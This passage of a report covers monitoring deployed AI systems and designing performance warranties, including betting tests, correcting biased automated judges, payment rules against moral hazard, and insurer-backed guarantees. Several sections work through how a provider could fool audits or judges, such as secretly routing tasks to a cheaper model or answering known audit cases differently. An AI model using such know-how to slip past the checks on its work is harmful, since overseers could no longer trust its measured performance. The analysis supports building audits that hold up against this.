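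Over twelve months at exactly 5%, however, the seller has a 38% chance of making at least one payment it does not owe. A betting test that runs all year keeps this chance at or below 5%, and it can catch a severe failure within days instead of at the end of the month, but the factory has to wait longer for compensation when the breach is small. The contract should therefore state whether δ applies to each month or to the whole term. It should also fix the rule for the stakes in advance, because two inspectors using different stakes can reach 20 at different times with the same parts.

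## What can be monitored when correct answers are late, costly or missing?

The betting test needs a correct answer for every case it uses, and for many deployed systems those answers are not available on demand. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) reports that expert review in healthcare, law and finance commonly costs several dollars a case, compared with cents for a verdict from a language model.

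### Where labels come from

| Source of labels | Who controls it | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes, such as a loan default | The customer, who sees the outcomes | Labels come late, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid |
| Human review of referred cases | The customer's staff | Covers only the cases where the system was unsure |
| Complaints | Whoever receives the output | Leaves out errors that nobody notices or minds |
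| Automated judges | Usually the seller, who picks the judge and writes its instructions | The judge may miss the same errors as the system |

Suppose that our factory's system sends 300 of a month's 1,000 parts to a human, who finds that the prediction sets for 10 of them lack the correct class, an error rate of 3.3%. The 700 parts that went straight to the bins include another 40 errors, so the true rate is 5%. The human labelled all 300 parts correctly, but the estimate is too low because those parts are not typical.

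Late labels cause a different bias, because good and bad outcomes take different amounts of time to become known. Six months after a bank approves 1,000 loans, 20 borrowers may have defaulted and 30 may have repaid early, with 950 loans still open. Counting only the finished loans gives a default rate of 40%, while treating the open ones as good gives 2%. Neither is a reliable estimate of the final default rate.

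### Monitoring without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first one's errors. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the second model on labelled data to predict from an input how large the first model's error will be.
2. On other labelled data, choose a threshold above which the second model flags a case. The threshold should catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a set share of all flags, such as 20%.
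3. In deployment, track the share of cases that the second model flags.
4. Subtract the share of false flags seen in step 2 and an allowance for sampling error. Raise an alarm if the result is clearly higher than the original share of correctly flagged errors.

For example, suppose the second model at first flagged 4% of the factory's parts, with real errors making up 3% of all parts and false flags 1%. If it later flags 12%, and false flags are still at most 1% of all parts, at least 11% of all parts must be real errors.

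The limit on false alarms depends on Amoukou and colleagues' assumption that false flags never become more common than they were in the labelled data. When they checked this assumption against the true labels in their experiments, it held only about half the time, although the excess was often below one percentage point.

The researchers created thousands of artificial shifts by removing groups from the training data and gradually bringing them back in deployment. The flagging method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The second model predicted the size of individual errors poorly, but it could still separate large errors from small ones. A simpler method, which averaged the predicted errors, detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. The researchers also used American census data to train income classifiers on one state in 2014 and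 test them on other states and years. In that test, the flagging method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms.

Like any method that monitors only the inputs, this one cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as tighter tolerances, or a worse model that the seller installs without notice. A warranty therefore needs at least some true labels.

### Random audits

In a random audit, an auditor picks cases at random and finds their correct answers. The auditor should pick them after the system has produced its final outputs. Otherwise, a seller who knows which cases will be checked can have a better model or a human answer them.

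Every case needs a known, non-zero chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal. The auditor divides each error by its case's chance of selection, adds up the results and divides by the total number of cases. This is called inverse-probability weighting. In the factory, the 300 referred parts already get a label, so their chance is 1. If each of the other 700 has a 10% chance, the inspector pulls about 70 from the bins and might find 4 errors. Each of these stands for 10, so the estimate is

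(10 + 4 × 10)/1,000 = 5%.

Without the weights it would be 14 errors in 370 parts, or 3.8%.

The weighted estimate is right on average but noisy. With 40 errors in the bins, its standard deviation is about 1.8 percentage points, so a month with exactly 50 errors could easily produce an estimate of 3% or 7%. A contract that pays out when the error count passes 50 needs a full inspection. If the contract relies on an audit instead, the payout has to depend on the estimate or on the strength of the evidence.

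The betting test also works on a random sample, but it has to wait for the labels to accumulate. At an audit rate of 1%, these are the waiting times for a 5% warranty:

| True error rate | Labels needed | Cases needed | Time at 1,000 cases a month | Time at 100,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | about 14,500 | 14.5 months | 3.5 hours |
| 6% | 3,020 | about 302,000 | 25 years | 3 days |

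A 1% audit is therefore adequate for a busy online service if someone can label 1,000 cases a day, but it is nearly useless for the factory.

### How a judge can hide a breach

An automated judge can label every case, but its mistakes can hide a breach of warranty. Suppose a service produces 10,000 answers a month under a warranty that at most 5% are wrong, and its true error rate is 6%. The judge, another language model, misses one error in five and never marks a correct answer as wrong. It flags 480 of the 600 errors, so the measured error rate is 4.8% and the seller appears to have kept the warranty. Judging more answers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct its bias.

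A judge can also make a kept warranty look breached. If the true error rate is 4%, and the judge still misses one error in five but also marks 2% of correct answers as wrong, the measured rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.02 × 96% = 5.1%. Real judges can be much further off. When Merad and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, it found a security risk in about 65.5% of them, while the experts found one in about 52.5%.

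The auditor can correct the figure by having humans label a random subsample and comparing their answers with the judge's. Let t be the share of real errors that the judge catches and f the share of correct answers that it wrongly marks as errors. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the judge's rate combines its correct and false findings:

judge's rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

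Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes for failure rates as

true rate = (judge's rate − f)/(t − f).

Here it gives (4.8% − 0)/(0.8 − 0) = 6%.

However, t and f are estimates. If humans label 500 answers and find 30 errors, of which the judge caught 24, the 95% range for t is 61% to 92%. Even if f is zero, the true rate could then be from 5.2% to 7.8%. The 470 correct answers could contain no false findings even if f were 0.6%, which would lower the corrected rate from 6% to 5.3%.

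When a judge is weak, it can be better to ignore it and use the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven gave a more precise corrected estimate than using the same number of human labels alone.

### Getting more from each human label

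Prediction-powered inference uses the same data in a different way. It starts from the judge's rate on all cases and adds the average difference between the human and the judge in the audited ones:

estimate = judge's rate + (human's errors − judge's errors)/audited cases.

In the example, the estimate is 4.8% + (30 − 24)/500 = 6%. Its standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the 500 human labels alone, so it is about as precise as an estimate from 2,000 human labels. The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is, because the added term removes the judge's bias. A bad judge does make the estimate less precise, but a refined version avoids most of that loss by giving the judge's verdicts less weight.

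The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited judged cases and the best weight, n human labels are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without the judge. In the test by Merad and colleagues, ρ was about 0.59, so the limit for 100 labels is about 153. They measured 143 to 157, and the higher values came from methods that also chose more carefully which conversations to label.

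When errors are rare, a cheap judge has to be very accurate to save any money. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often to pay for the better label when each kind has a known price. If the cheap judge's average squared error is close to or above the variance of the true labels, the rule is to pay for the better label every time. At a 5% error rate that variance is 0.0475. A judge whose right-or-wrong verdicts are correct 95% of the time has an average squared error of 0.05, so it saves nothing under this rule. It is no more accurate than a judge that approves every answer.

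Gains in monitoring have been modest so far. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined one human label with 15 judged cases at each step to monitor a small language model. The model's questions became harder, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the human labels alone, which shortened the delay after step 280 by 12%. With the strongest judge, it came at about step 450. In a similar test on images, a method that used no labels never raised an alarm.

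Active labelling audits uncertain cases more often. Each case has a known chance of selection, and the auditor divides the difference between the human's and the judge's labels by that chance. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) used this method to compare how common enlarged hearts were in chest X-rays of patients over and under 40. Matching its precision with randomly chosen labels would have taken nearly three times as many. Angelopoulos and Eisenstein's group needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often people would prefer one chatbot to another. But the labels they treated as expensive came from another language model, and the target precision was 5 percentage points, which is far too coarse for a 5% warranty.

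Ma and Candès warn that active labelling is brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy. If the auditor checks 1% of confident answers, each error found among them that the judge missed counts as 100 errors, which moves the estimate for 10,000 answers by one percentage point. A minimum audit rate for every case limits this effect.

### Old labels and new models

Reusing last year's human labels saves money but can hide a breach. According to Merad and colleagues, using an older labelled set is the typical way to break the assumptions of prediction-powered inference. Suppose the true error rate was 2% when the humans labelled the data and the judge reported 1.6%, so the correction was 0.4 points. Adding 0.4 points to the 4.8% the judge reports this month gives 5.2%, when the true rate is 6%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this problem as long as the judge's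 rates t and f have not changed.

A model update can change these rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judges by t − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting the judge's figures for both models with human labels from only one could put the worse model ahead, with apparent confidence. For the service in our example, suppose an update raises the true error rate to 8% and the judge now misses half the errors. The judge reports 4%, and the old correction turns this into 4%/0.8 = 5%, the warranted level. The auditor therefore needs fresh human labels after every update.

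### An audit protocol

The parties also have to decide how to count an audited case that gets no label. In the factory, each part from the bins represents ten, so if three of the 70 are lost, the estimate could be anywhere from 5% to 8%. If missing parts were left out of the count, the party that lost them could benefit, so a safer rule counts each missing label against whoever was responsible for it.

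Human labels can be wrong too. Merad and colleagues list disagreement between experts as an open problem for their methods, so the contract should say whose answer is final. For the factory, the full protocol might look like this:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of all parts sorted in a month whose set lacks the correct class under the tolerances in the contract, estimated with inverse-probability weights |
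| Sampler | The seller closes each day's log of outputs, and then an outside auditor draws the sample. Referred parts have a 100% chance of selection and all others 10%. |
| Labeller | An inspector whose pay does not depend on the result and who cannot see the system's answer. A second inspector relabels a random tenth of the sample, and a named third person settles disagreements. |
| Delay | Each part counts towards the month in which the system sorted it. The auditor calculates the month's figure ten days after the month ends, when all labels are due. |
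| Missing labels | An error if the seller lost the record, and correct if the factory lost the part. If the inspector failed to label it, the auditor reports the estimate both ways. |
| Records | The photograph, output, model version, cut-off, chance of selection, result of the draw, label, inspector and times, kept until the deadline for claims has passed |

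## Can payment terms stop a provider from gaming the warranty?

The factory can learn from an audit how often the system errs, but the seller knows things that the audit cannot show in time. Before signing, the seller may know that its product is weak. This leads to what economists call adverse selection, where the sellers keenest to get an approval or insurance cover may be those whose products are most likely to fail. After signing, the seller decides how much to spend on running the system and can save money by lowering quality in ways the factory cannot see, a problem known as moral hazard. A test before signing can help with adverse selection, but it can't reveal what the seller will decide later, so limiting moral hazard requires payment terms that run for the whole contract.

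### Making weak products unprofitable

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) explains adverse selection with an example from drug approval. A company can pay $10 million for a trial that approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million and runs it. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective, even though the test is the same.

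The same arithmetic applies to our factory. Suppose the seller must pay €10,000 for an independent test of 59 parts, and the factory signs only if the system makes no errors. A system with a 5% error rate passes 4.8% of the time. If the contract is worth €200,000 to the seller, that chance of winning it is worth about €9,700, less than the test costs. If the contract is worth €1 million, the chance is worth €48,500, and a seller with a weak system will take the test. The factory would then have to demand 90 parts without an error, a test that a system with a 5% error rate passes just under 1% of the time. The factory should therefore set the confidence level so that a weak system's chance of passing is no higher than the cost of the test divided by the value of the contract.

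More generally, let C be the cost of the test and f(Z) the seller's reward after the result Z. Products that fall short of the requirement are unprofitable if the expected value of f(Z) is at most C for each of them. Then f(Z)/C is an e-value, a non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 and the single-test counterpart of the e-process used for monitoring. Bates and colleagues prove that the correspondence is exact, so multiplying any e-value by C gives a payment rule. Ramdas and Wang give an example that uses the p-value p. A reward of C/p would have an infinite average for a useless product, but a reward of C/(2√p) averages no more than C. If the test costs €10,000, the second rule pays €50,000 for a p-value of 0.01 and €500,000 for a p-value of 0.0001.

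Bates and colleagues also show that these contracts give the best worst-case outcome to a buyer who doesn't know how many sellers are weak. If nearly all sellers are weak, any contract that attracts them harms the buyer, while these contracts deter them and leave the buyer no worse off than before.

Repeated attempts don't defeat the scheme, because a seller with a 5% error rate would need about 21 tests on average to win the €200,000 contract, and those tests would cost about €206,000. This works only if the seller pays for every test, since a weak seller has nothing to lose if the factory pays. The model also assumes that sellers know exactly how good their products are, so the scheme does not deter a seller who sincerely overestimates a weak system. But the model leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which also deter weak sellers in practice.

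### Paying sellers to state their quality honestly

A buyer may also want the seller to say how good the product is, so that the warranty can start from a realistic level. Rewards based on e-values do not automatically encourage honesty. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, considers a product whose measured benefit follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the seller claims a mean of m and the reward is the usual likelihood ratio multiplied by C, the expected reward is

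C × exp(mμ/σ²).

With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, a seller who reports μ honestly earns 1.28 × C on average, but one who claims μ = 2 earns 2.72 × C. The seller can also lie about σ. A seller whose product has no benefit could claim a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, and would then expect to earn 1.55 × C, making the useless product profitable again.

Statisticians call σ a nuisance parameter because it affects the result but the buyer does not care about it. Ramdas constructs rewards that solve both problems. One compares a bell-shaped score centred on the claimed mean with another centred on zero. Its expected value is highest when the seller claims the true mean, whatever σ is. A seller can profit on average from any product with a real benefit, but not from a useless one. For non-negative measurements of any shape with a finite mean, he shows that two independent observations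 are enough.

A warranty on a plain error rate doesn't have this problem, since the rate also determines how much the results vary. The problem arises when the contract measures something in euros, such as the savings from each day's sorting. The proofs assume that the seller makes its claim before a test that the buyer can verify. They don't cover the case where the seller also chooses when to stop the test, which Ramdas leaves for future work.

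### Why ordinary success fees fail

In a service contract, the customer often chooses when to stop. Velasevic and colleagues show that this freedom can break payment schemes that would otherwise prevent moral hazard. Their example uses two Anthropic models on 50 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, but Opus cost 3.36 times as much to run. Suppose a task costs the provider €1 with Sonnet and €3.36 with Opus. The provider has promised Opus, and the customer sees only whether each task succeeds.

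A flat fee per task gives the provider no reason to keep its promise to use the better model. A fee per success can work if the customer always stays for a fixed number of tasks. The better model produces 0.11 more successes per task, so a fee of €21.45 per success just covers its extra cost of €2.36 per task. However, a customer with one hard problem may leave after the first success, and the provider then receives one fee whichever model it used. Reaching that success costs €3.36/0.61 = €5.51 on average with the better model and €1/0.50 = €2.00 with the cheaper one. Using the cheaper model therefore saves the provider €3.51 on average, whatever the fee. For such a customer, a success fee works only if the ratio of the better model's success rate to the cheaper one's is at least as large as the ratio of their costs. Here the ratios are 1.22 and 3.36.

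For a fixed number of pass-or-fail tasks, a large sum paid only if every task succeeds motivates the provider to use the better model at the lowest expected payment. But a customer who leaves after the first failure never pays that sum. Before that failure, the provider spends an average of €8.62 with the better model and €2.00 with the cheaper one, so it again prefers to cheat.

### A payment that works for every exit

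Velasevic and colleagues propose that the customer pay a fixed sum B on leaving if the record fits the promised model at least as well as the cheaper one. The test uses a running likelihood ratio M that starts at 1. Each success multiplies M by 0.50/0.61 = 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39 = 1.28. The provider gets B if M is at most 1, which in this example means that at least about 55.5% of the tasks succeeded.

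The smallest B that works is the largest value, over all the rules a customer might use for leaving, of

(extra cost of the promised model) / (total variation distance between the two models' records at exit).

The distance is the difference between the two models' chances of earning B. The provider keeps its promise if B times that difference covers the extra cost. If the customer leaves after one task, B must be at least €2.36/0.11 = €21.45. If the customer leaves after 25 tasks, the extra cost is €59 and the distance is 0.42, so B must be at least about €140. A customer who may leave at any point up to the 25th task has to offer at least €140, and possibly more, because B must be large enough under every exit rule. The number of possible rules is enormous, but a computer can find the one that requires the largest B by working backwards from the last task and comparing the effects of leaving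 and staying at each possible record.

The formula minimises the largest possible payment, not the average one, so a customer who leaves after one successful task would owe the full €140. Velasevic and colleagues assume a single payment at the end for simplicity and note that refunds can turn it into monthly or per-use charges.

### Protecting an honest provider

The rule M ≤ 1 often lets customers avoid paying honest providers. If the first task fails, which happens 39% of the time with the better model, the customer can leave without paying. A customer who waits as long as necessary and leaves as soon as M exceeds 1 would avoid paying an honest provider about 85% of the time.

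Under a more lenient rule, the provider receives B if M is at most 1/α. By Ville's inequality, a provider that runs the promised model then has at most probability α of losing the payment, no matter when the customer leaves. With α = 5%, the provider loses the payment only if M exceeds 20.

This protection makes it harder to deter cheating, and sometimes no payment is large enough. After one task, M can't be higher than 1.28. If α is 0.78 or less, a customer who leaves at that point always has to pay, so the provider can cheat without risk. Protecting the provider therefore requires a minimum stay. The theory allows this, because a step can be a single task or a whole month of them. The table shows the payment needed if the customer leaves after one step:

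| Tasks in the step | The provider is paid if | Better model loses the payment | Cheaper model loses the payment | Saving from cheating | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M ≤ 1 | 39% | 50% | €2.36 | €21 |
| 100 | M ≤ 1 | 13% | 86% | €236 | €321 |
| 100 | M ≤ 20 | 0.6% | 38% | €236 | €627 |
| 1,000 | M ≤ 20 | under 0.01% | 99.9% | €2,360 | €2,363 |

With 1,000 tasks, the test separates the two models so well that the payment needs to be only slightly larger than the saving, and an honest provider almost never loses the payment.

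These figures apply only if the provider uses the same model for every task. In the last row, a provider who secretly sends 30% of the tasks to the cheaper model saves €708 and loses the payment only about 3.4% of the time, so its expected loss is about €80. Deterring that mixture would take a payment of more than €20,000. Velasevic and colleagues prove their result for a choice between two policies, and they found that a contract designed against one alternative may or may not deter others. In one calculation, a contract for Claude Sonnet 4.5 deterred switching to any other Claude model on the leaderboard. In a synthetic example, a contract could fail to deter switching to a model that was both less accurate and more expensive than the one it was designed against.

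### When the customer knows only the promised level

A customer who doesn't know how well the cheaper model performs, or even that it exists, can replace M with the betting score used for monitoring, which needs only the promised success rate s₀. The customer then pays B if the score is at most 1/α. A provider whose success rate never drops below s₀ has the same protection as before.

With s₀ = 0.61 and a stake of 0.46, each success again multiplies the score by 0.82 and each failure by 1.28, so this version is as good as the original. Changing the stake slightly raises the required payment only a little. But calculating B requires the success rates and costs of both models, so a customer who knows only s₀ can run the test fairly but cannot tell whether the payment is large enough to prevent cheating.

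The theory also assumes that the customer can dictate the terms, alone or together with other customers. That may be realistic for a large company commissioning its own system, but less so for a small firm buying access to a popular model. The assumption that customers leave at the worst possible moment probably makes the payment larger than an ordinary customer would need to offer. The theory also leaves out competition, which may already give a provider some reason to keep quality up.

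### Fewer errors can mean larger losses

A seller who owes money for errors has a reason to reduce the number of errors, even if the remaining ones cost much more. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) studies this with a model of AI systems that read mammograms. A false alarm costs about $1,200 to $2,500 in further tests, while a missed cancer can lead to a malpractice payment of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

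They compared the decision threshold that maximises accuracy with the one that minimises tail risk, which they define as the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios. The share of wrong answers follows from their other figures:

| Setting and threshold | Patients flagged | Cancers found | Wrong answers | Tail risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, highest accuracy | 12% | 61% | about 9% | about $40 million |
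| Diagnosis, lowest tail risk | 71% | 98% | about 56% | $10 million |
| Screening, highest accuracy | 0.01% | 1% | about 0.8% | about $39 million |
| Screening, lowest tail risk | 16% | 67% | about 16% | $22 million |

In the diagnostic setting, the more accurate threshold flags a patient only if cancer is more likely than not. In the worst scenarios, a missed cancer counts 44 times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold that minimises tail risk flags anyone whose probability of cancer is above 1/45, or 2.2%. The more accurate threshold has about four times as much tail risk, yet it would meet a warranty that allowed at most 10% wrong answers, while the safer threshold would not.

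An insurer could require the safer threshold as a condition of cover and check it through signed settings and decision logs. In the model, this requirement benefited a diagnostic provider that had been maximising accuracy, but the extra false alarms left a screening provider that had already minimised its average loss worse off. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore suggest some flexibility, such as a premium that depends on the threshold.

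The dollar figures come from simulated scenarios. There was no history of claims against such algorithms, so the researchers assumed, for example, that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim, based on data about human doctors. The problem can arise whenever one kind of error costs much more than another. This is true in our factory too, so its warranty should count losses in euros, with a cap for each part.

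### How long the contract should last

A longer contract spreads the cost of testing and retraining over more months, but it also gives the model more time to get worse. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki choose the length that minimises the average cost per month. If renewal costs K and the monthly cost of the extra risk grows by s every month, the best length is

√(2K/s) months.

If renewal costs €5,000 and the monthly cost of the extra risk rises by €100 each month, the factory should renew every ten months. If the system deteriorates four times as fast, the factory should renew every five months.

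In the mammography model, they set the renewal cost at 5% of the initial tail risk and let the measure of the system's ability to separate sick from healthy patients decay at 10% or 60% a year. These are the best contract lengths with the threshold left alone:

| Setting | Slow drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 25 months | 12 months |
| Diagnosis | 32 months | 25 months |

Adjusting the threshold during the contract extended the diagnostic figure for slow drift to 47 months, but only retraining brought the risk back to its original level. These lengths apply to a gradual, predictable decline. A new steel supplier can raise the factory's error rate overnight, so the contract also needs monitoring and a right to reopen the terms.

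### One warranty design

The results fit together in a contract with five terms:

| Term | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The seller pays for an independent test before signing, with a pass mark that depends on the value of the contract | Keeps out sellers who know their system is weak | Proof, with calculations for drug trials |
| The warranty counts losses in euros, with a cap for each part | Removes the reward for avoiding cheap errors at the price of expensive ones | Simulated mammography scenarios |
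| The customer withholds part of each month's fee and releases it unless the betting score is above 1/α | Makes it unprofitable to switch to a worse system | Proof for two policies, with calculations from leaderboard data |
| The parties can leave only at the end of a month | Provides enough cases to catch a cheat without punishing an honest seller | The calculations for different step lengths above |
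| The warranty expires after a period based on the expected drift, and renewal requires a new test | Limits the time that a deteriorating model stays under warranty | Proof, with simulated drift at assumed rates |

All of this evidence is theoretical or simulated. Velasevic and colleagues used the real success rates and costs of commercial models, but they calculated how a provider would respond rather than observing a real provider's response.

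Like the withheld fee, the factory's existing €10,000 remedy gives the seller some reason not to switch to a cheaper, less accurate system. A system that errs on 3% of parts almost never makes more than 50 errors in 1,000, but one that errs on 6% does so in about 90% of months. Switching from the first to the second therefore costs the seller about €9,000 a month in remedies on average, which is enough to deter it if the cheaper system saves less than that.

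That calculation requires someone to inspect every part. If the factory inspects only 100 random parts a month and the seller pays when more than five are wrong, an honest seller pays in 8% of months and one who has switched to the cheaper system pays in 56%. The cost of switching drops to about €4,800. Raising the remedy to €19,000 would restore the original deterrent, but an honest seller would then pay about €1,500 a month on average because of bad luck, and would presumably add that to the price.

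## What do insurer-backed AI performance guarantees cover?

A seller can buy insurance that reimburses it for what it owes customers under a performance warranty. Munich Re has sold this insurance since 2018, when it covered a fraud-detection model, and now calls it aiSure. If our factory's seller had such a policy, the factory would still get its €10,000 for March, but most of the money would ultimately come from the insurer.

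According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the insurer first examines how the provider builds, monitors and updates the model, looking for weaknesses such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The premium depends on how good the model is and how stable its performance has been. According to Prosiegel, the review also covers stress tests and differences in performance over time and between subsets of the data. This can reveal problems that an overall average hides, such as poor performance on a difficult alloy or a slow drift, but past data contain only the shifts that have already happened.

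Munich Re also sells cover to companies that use AI themselves. In an example from its *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays for losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. Settling a claim requires estimating how a human would have valued a house that only the model valued.

Munich Re tells providers that an insured guarantee can replace a long trial with each customer. But a trial is also the customer's best chance to collect its own labelled cases. Without a trial, the factory with the dull alloy would learn about its 23% error rate only after signing.

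### Mosaic's thresholds

In March 2026, The Royal Gazette reported that the insurer Mosaic had partnered with aiSure to offer up to €15 million of cover, which the newspaper converted to about $16 million. The policy pays for financial losses when a system misses an agreed accuracy target. Bertram's examples include a valuation model that comes within 10% of the final sale price and a fraud detector that catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The parties monitor performance using existing data on predictions and real outcomes.

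Data on those outcomes can be incomplete. A house that never sells has no sale price, and undiscovered fraud doesn't count as a miss.

A detection rate is also based only on the cracked parts, not on all the parts inspected. If 2% of our factory's parts are cracked, a month of 1,000 parts contains about 20 cracked ones, so a 95% detection promise allows one miss. A detector that catches 95% of cracks in the long run would miss two or more in about 26% of such months. The 59 cases needed to certify a 5% miss rate would all have to be cracked parts, which would take about three months to collect.

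Munich Re calls Mosaic's cover "parametric-like". A fully parametric policy pays a fixed amount after a measured event, such as an earthquake above a certain magnitude, without requiring proof of a loss. Whether Mosaic's cover pays seems to depend on a measured threshold, but the amount still depends on what the provider owes its customer.

### Deep Instinct's false alarms

Deep Instinct sells software that uses a neural network to detect malware. In March 2021, it announced two warranties and said it had bought a policy from the Munich Re Group to back them (Deep Instinct, 2021). One limits false alarms, in which the software flags a harmless file. The other pays up to $3 million after a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money.

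Press reports give different figures for Deep Instinct's promised false-alarm rate. SC Media's *Deep Instinct to offer $3 million ransomware warranty* puts it at less than 1%, while Global Security Mag's *Deep Instinct Launches a combined ransomware and low false-positive warranty* puts it below 0.1%. The contract contains neither percentage; Deep Instinct instead promises at most 0.1 false alarms per purchased device per quarter, or up to 500 a quarter for a customer with 5,000 devices.

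The error rate this limit implies depends on how many harmless files each device checks. It is 1% for ten files a quarter and 0.1% for 100. A computer in daily use probably checks many more, so the promise may be stricter than either report suggests.

However, Deep Instinct owes nothing unless the count exceeds the limit in two consecutive quarters. Suppose an update makes the model flag a harmless program that every employee uses. The customer with 5,000 devices could get 5,000 false alarms in a day, ten times the quarterly limit, but Deep Instinct may pay nothing if it fixes the problem before the next quarter. The warranty therefore protects against lasting underperformance but not much against a single large failure. The count excludes files that the customer has marked as safe and files "typically identified with certain enterprise applications".

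The payment is 25% of the annual fee "for each single Eligible Device" multiplied by the number of excess alarms, up to 150% of the annual fee for all devices. The wording is ambiguous. If the 25% applies to the fee for one device, the customer with 5,000 devices would receive 0.5% of its annual bill for 100 excess alarms. If it applies to the combined fee for all devices, six excess alarms would reach the cap.

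Deep Instinct itself decides whether it has underperformed, and the insurer must then approve the payment. The customer has only three days after the second quarter ends to report the problem and cannot claim directly from the insurer. An independent auditor would be better placed to settle a dispute over which files were harmless.

The update terms are more favourable to the customer, since every new version has to meet the same limit. In return, customers have to install each new model within 30 days of its release.

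### The $3 million ransomware warranty

A single successful attack can trigger Deep Instinct's ransomware warranty, so the warranty does not depend on an error rate. The company reimburses the costs of recovery, legal advice and forensic work, up to the lower of a yearly cap and a limit per infected device. The yearly cap is $500,000, $2 million or $3 million, depending on the number of licences, and the limit per device is $1,500, $1,250 or $1,000. If the smallest amount per device goes with the largest cap, as the order in the contract suggests, an attack would have to infect 3,000 devices to reach $3 million. Under the same terms, the company would pay at most $100,000 for an attack on 100 devices.

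Another clause in the posted template limits the total to $2 million a year, so a customer who expects $3 million should have that clause corrected before signing. SC Media also reported that the warranty covers business interruption and lost business, but the contract excludes both, as well as the ransom and replacement hardware.

The contract excludes attacks from certain sources, such as the customer's own staff or a state at war, although the source may be hard to prove. It does not limit how an attacker may disguise the malware.

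Deep Instinct also restricts who can have the warranties. At first it accepted only American customers with more than 10,000 devices, according to its *Two Industry-leading Warranties Support a Unique Customer Promise* (2021). By November 2021, its *Eligibility* (2021) required at least 5,000 licences for two years or more, and also allowed customers in Britain, Germany and France. Companies that manage security for others are ineligible. Companies with programming tools on more than 20% of their devices are also ineligible unless Deep Instinct agrees to an exception. Programmers constantly create files that no malware detector has seen before, so this rule probably excludes some of the customers whose data differ most from the training data.

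It is unclear whether new customers can still get these warranties. Munich Re's product page still lists Deep Instinct as an aiSure case, and the contracts remain online, but the eligibility rules date from 2021.

### Who insures MKIII's loan model?

MKIII sells American credit unions a model that predicts loan defaults, and two companies say they insure it. According to Munich Re's *Case Study* from August 2025, aiSure covers MKIII's losses from inaccurate predictions, and an insurer in the Munich Re Group underwrites the policy. In November, Armilla (2025), a Canadian agency that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, announced that it had tested and insured the same model. Armilla's warranty pays for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below thresholds Armilla has checked.

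Armilla and Munich Re do not mention each other. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* describes MKIII's warranty as insured through Armilla's own product. Armilla does not seem to have replaced Munich Re, though, because Instnt and MKIII's *Instnt and MarkIII Launch Industry's First "Double-Indemnity" Solution* (2026) still names Munich Re's aiSure as the backer and quotes a Munich Re underwriter. The two policies may cover different promises or different layers of the same loss, but none of these documents explains how the insurers would divide a claim.

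The definition of an inaccurate prediction matters even more. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of a group of borrowers will default, and 8% do because of a recession. According to Munich Re's product page, the cover includes data drift and shifts in borrower behaviour, so the policy might pay for the extra 3%. If exactly 5% default, the lender still loses money on those loans, but the prediction was right and Munich Re promises to cover only losses from wrong predictions. In the announcement with Instnt, MKIII says it covers "the credit risk", which suggests that it would compensate the lender in both cases.

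Since defaults can come late, a credit union would also need to know how long the cover lasts after it approves a loan. MKIII describes fraud as the only gap in its cover. Instnt insures lenders against this risk, covering applicants who use false identities or never intend to repay.

### A warranty or liability insurance?

Armilla also offers performance warranties to other AI vendors. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* gives examples including a contract-review tool, a chatbot for law firms and an assistant for a bank's financial advisers. The warranty on the bank's assistant covers resistance to jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Armilla gives no threshold for any of these warranties, so an outsider cannot tell how many successful jailbreaks would count as a breach.

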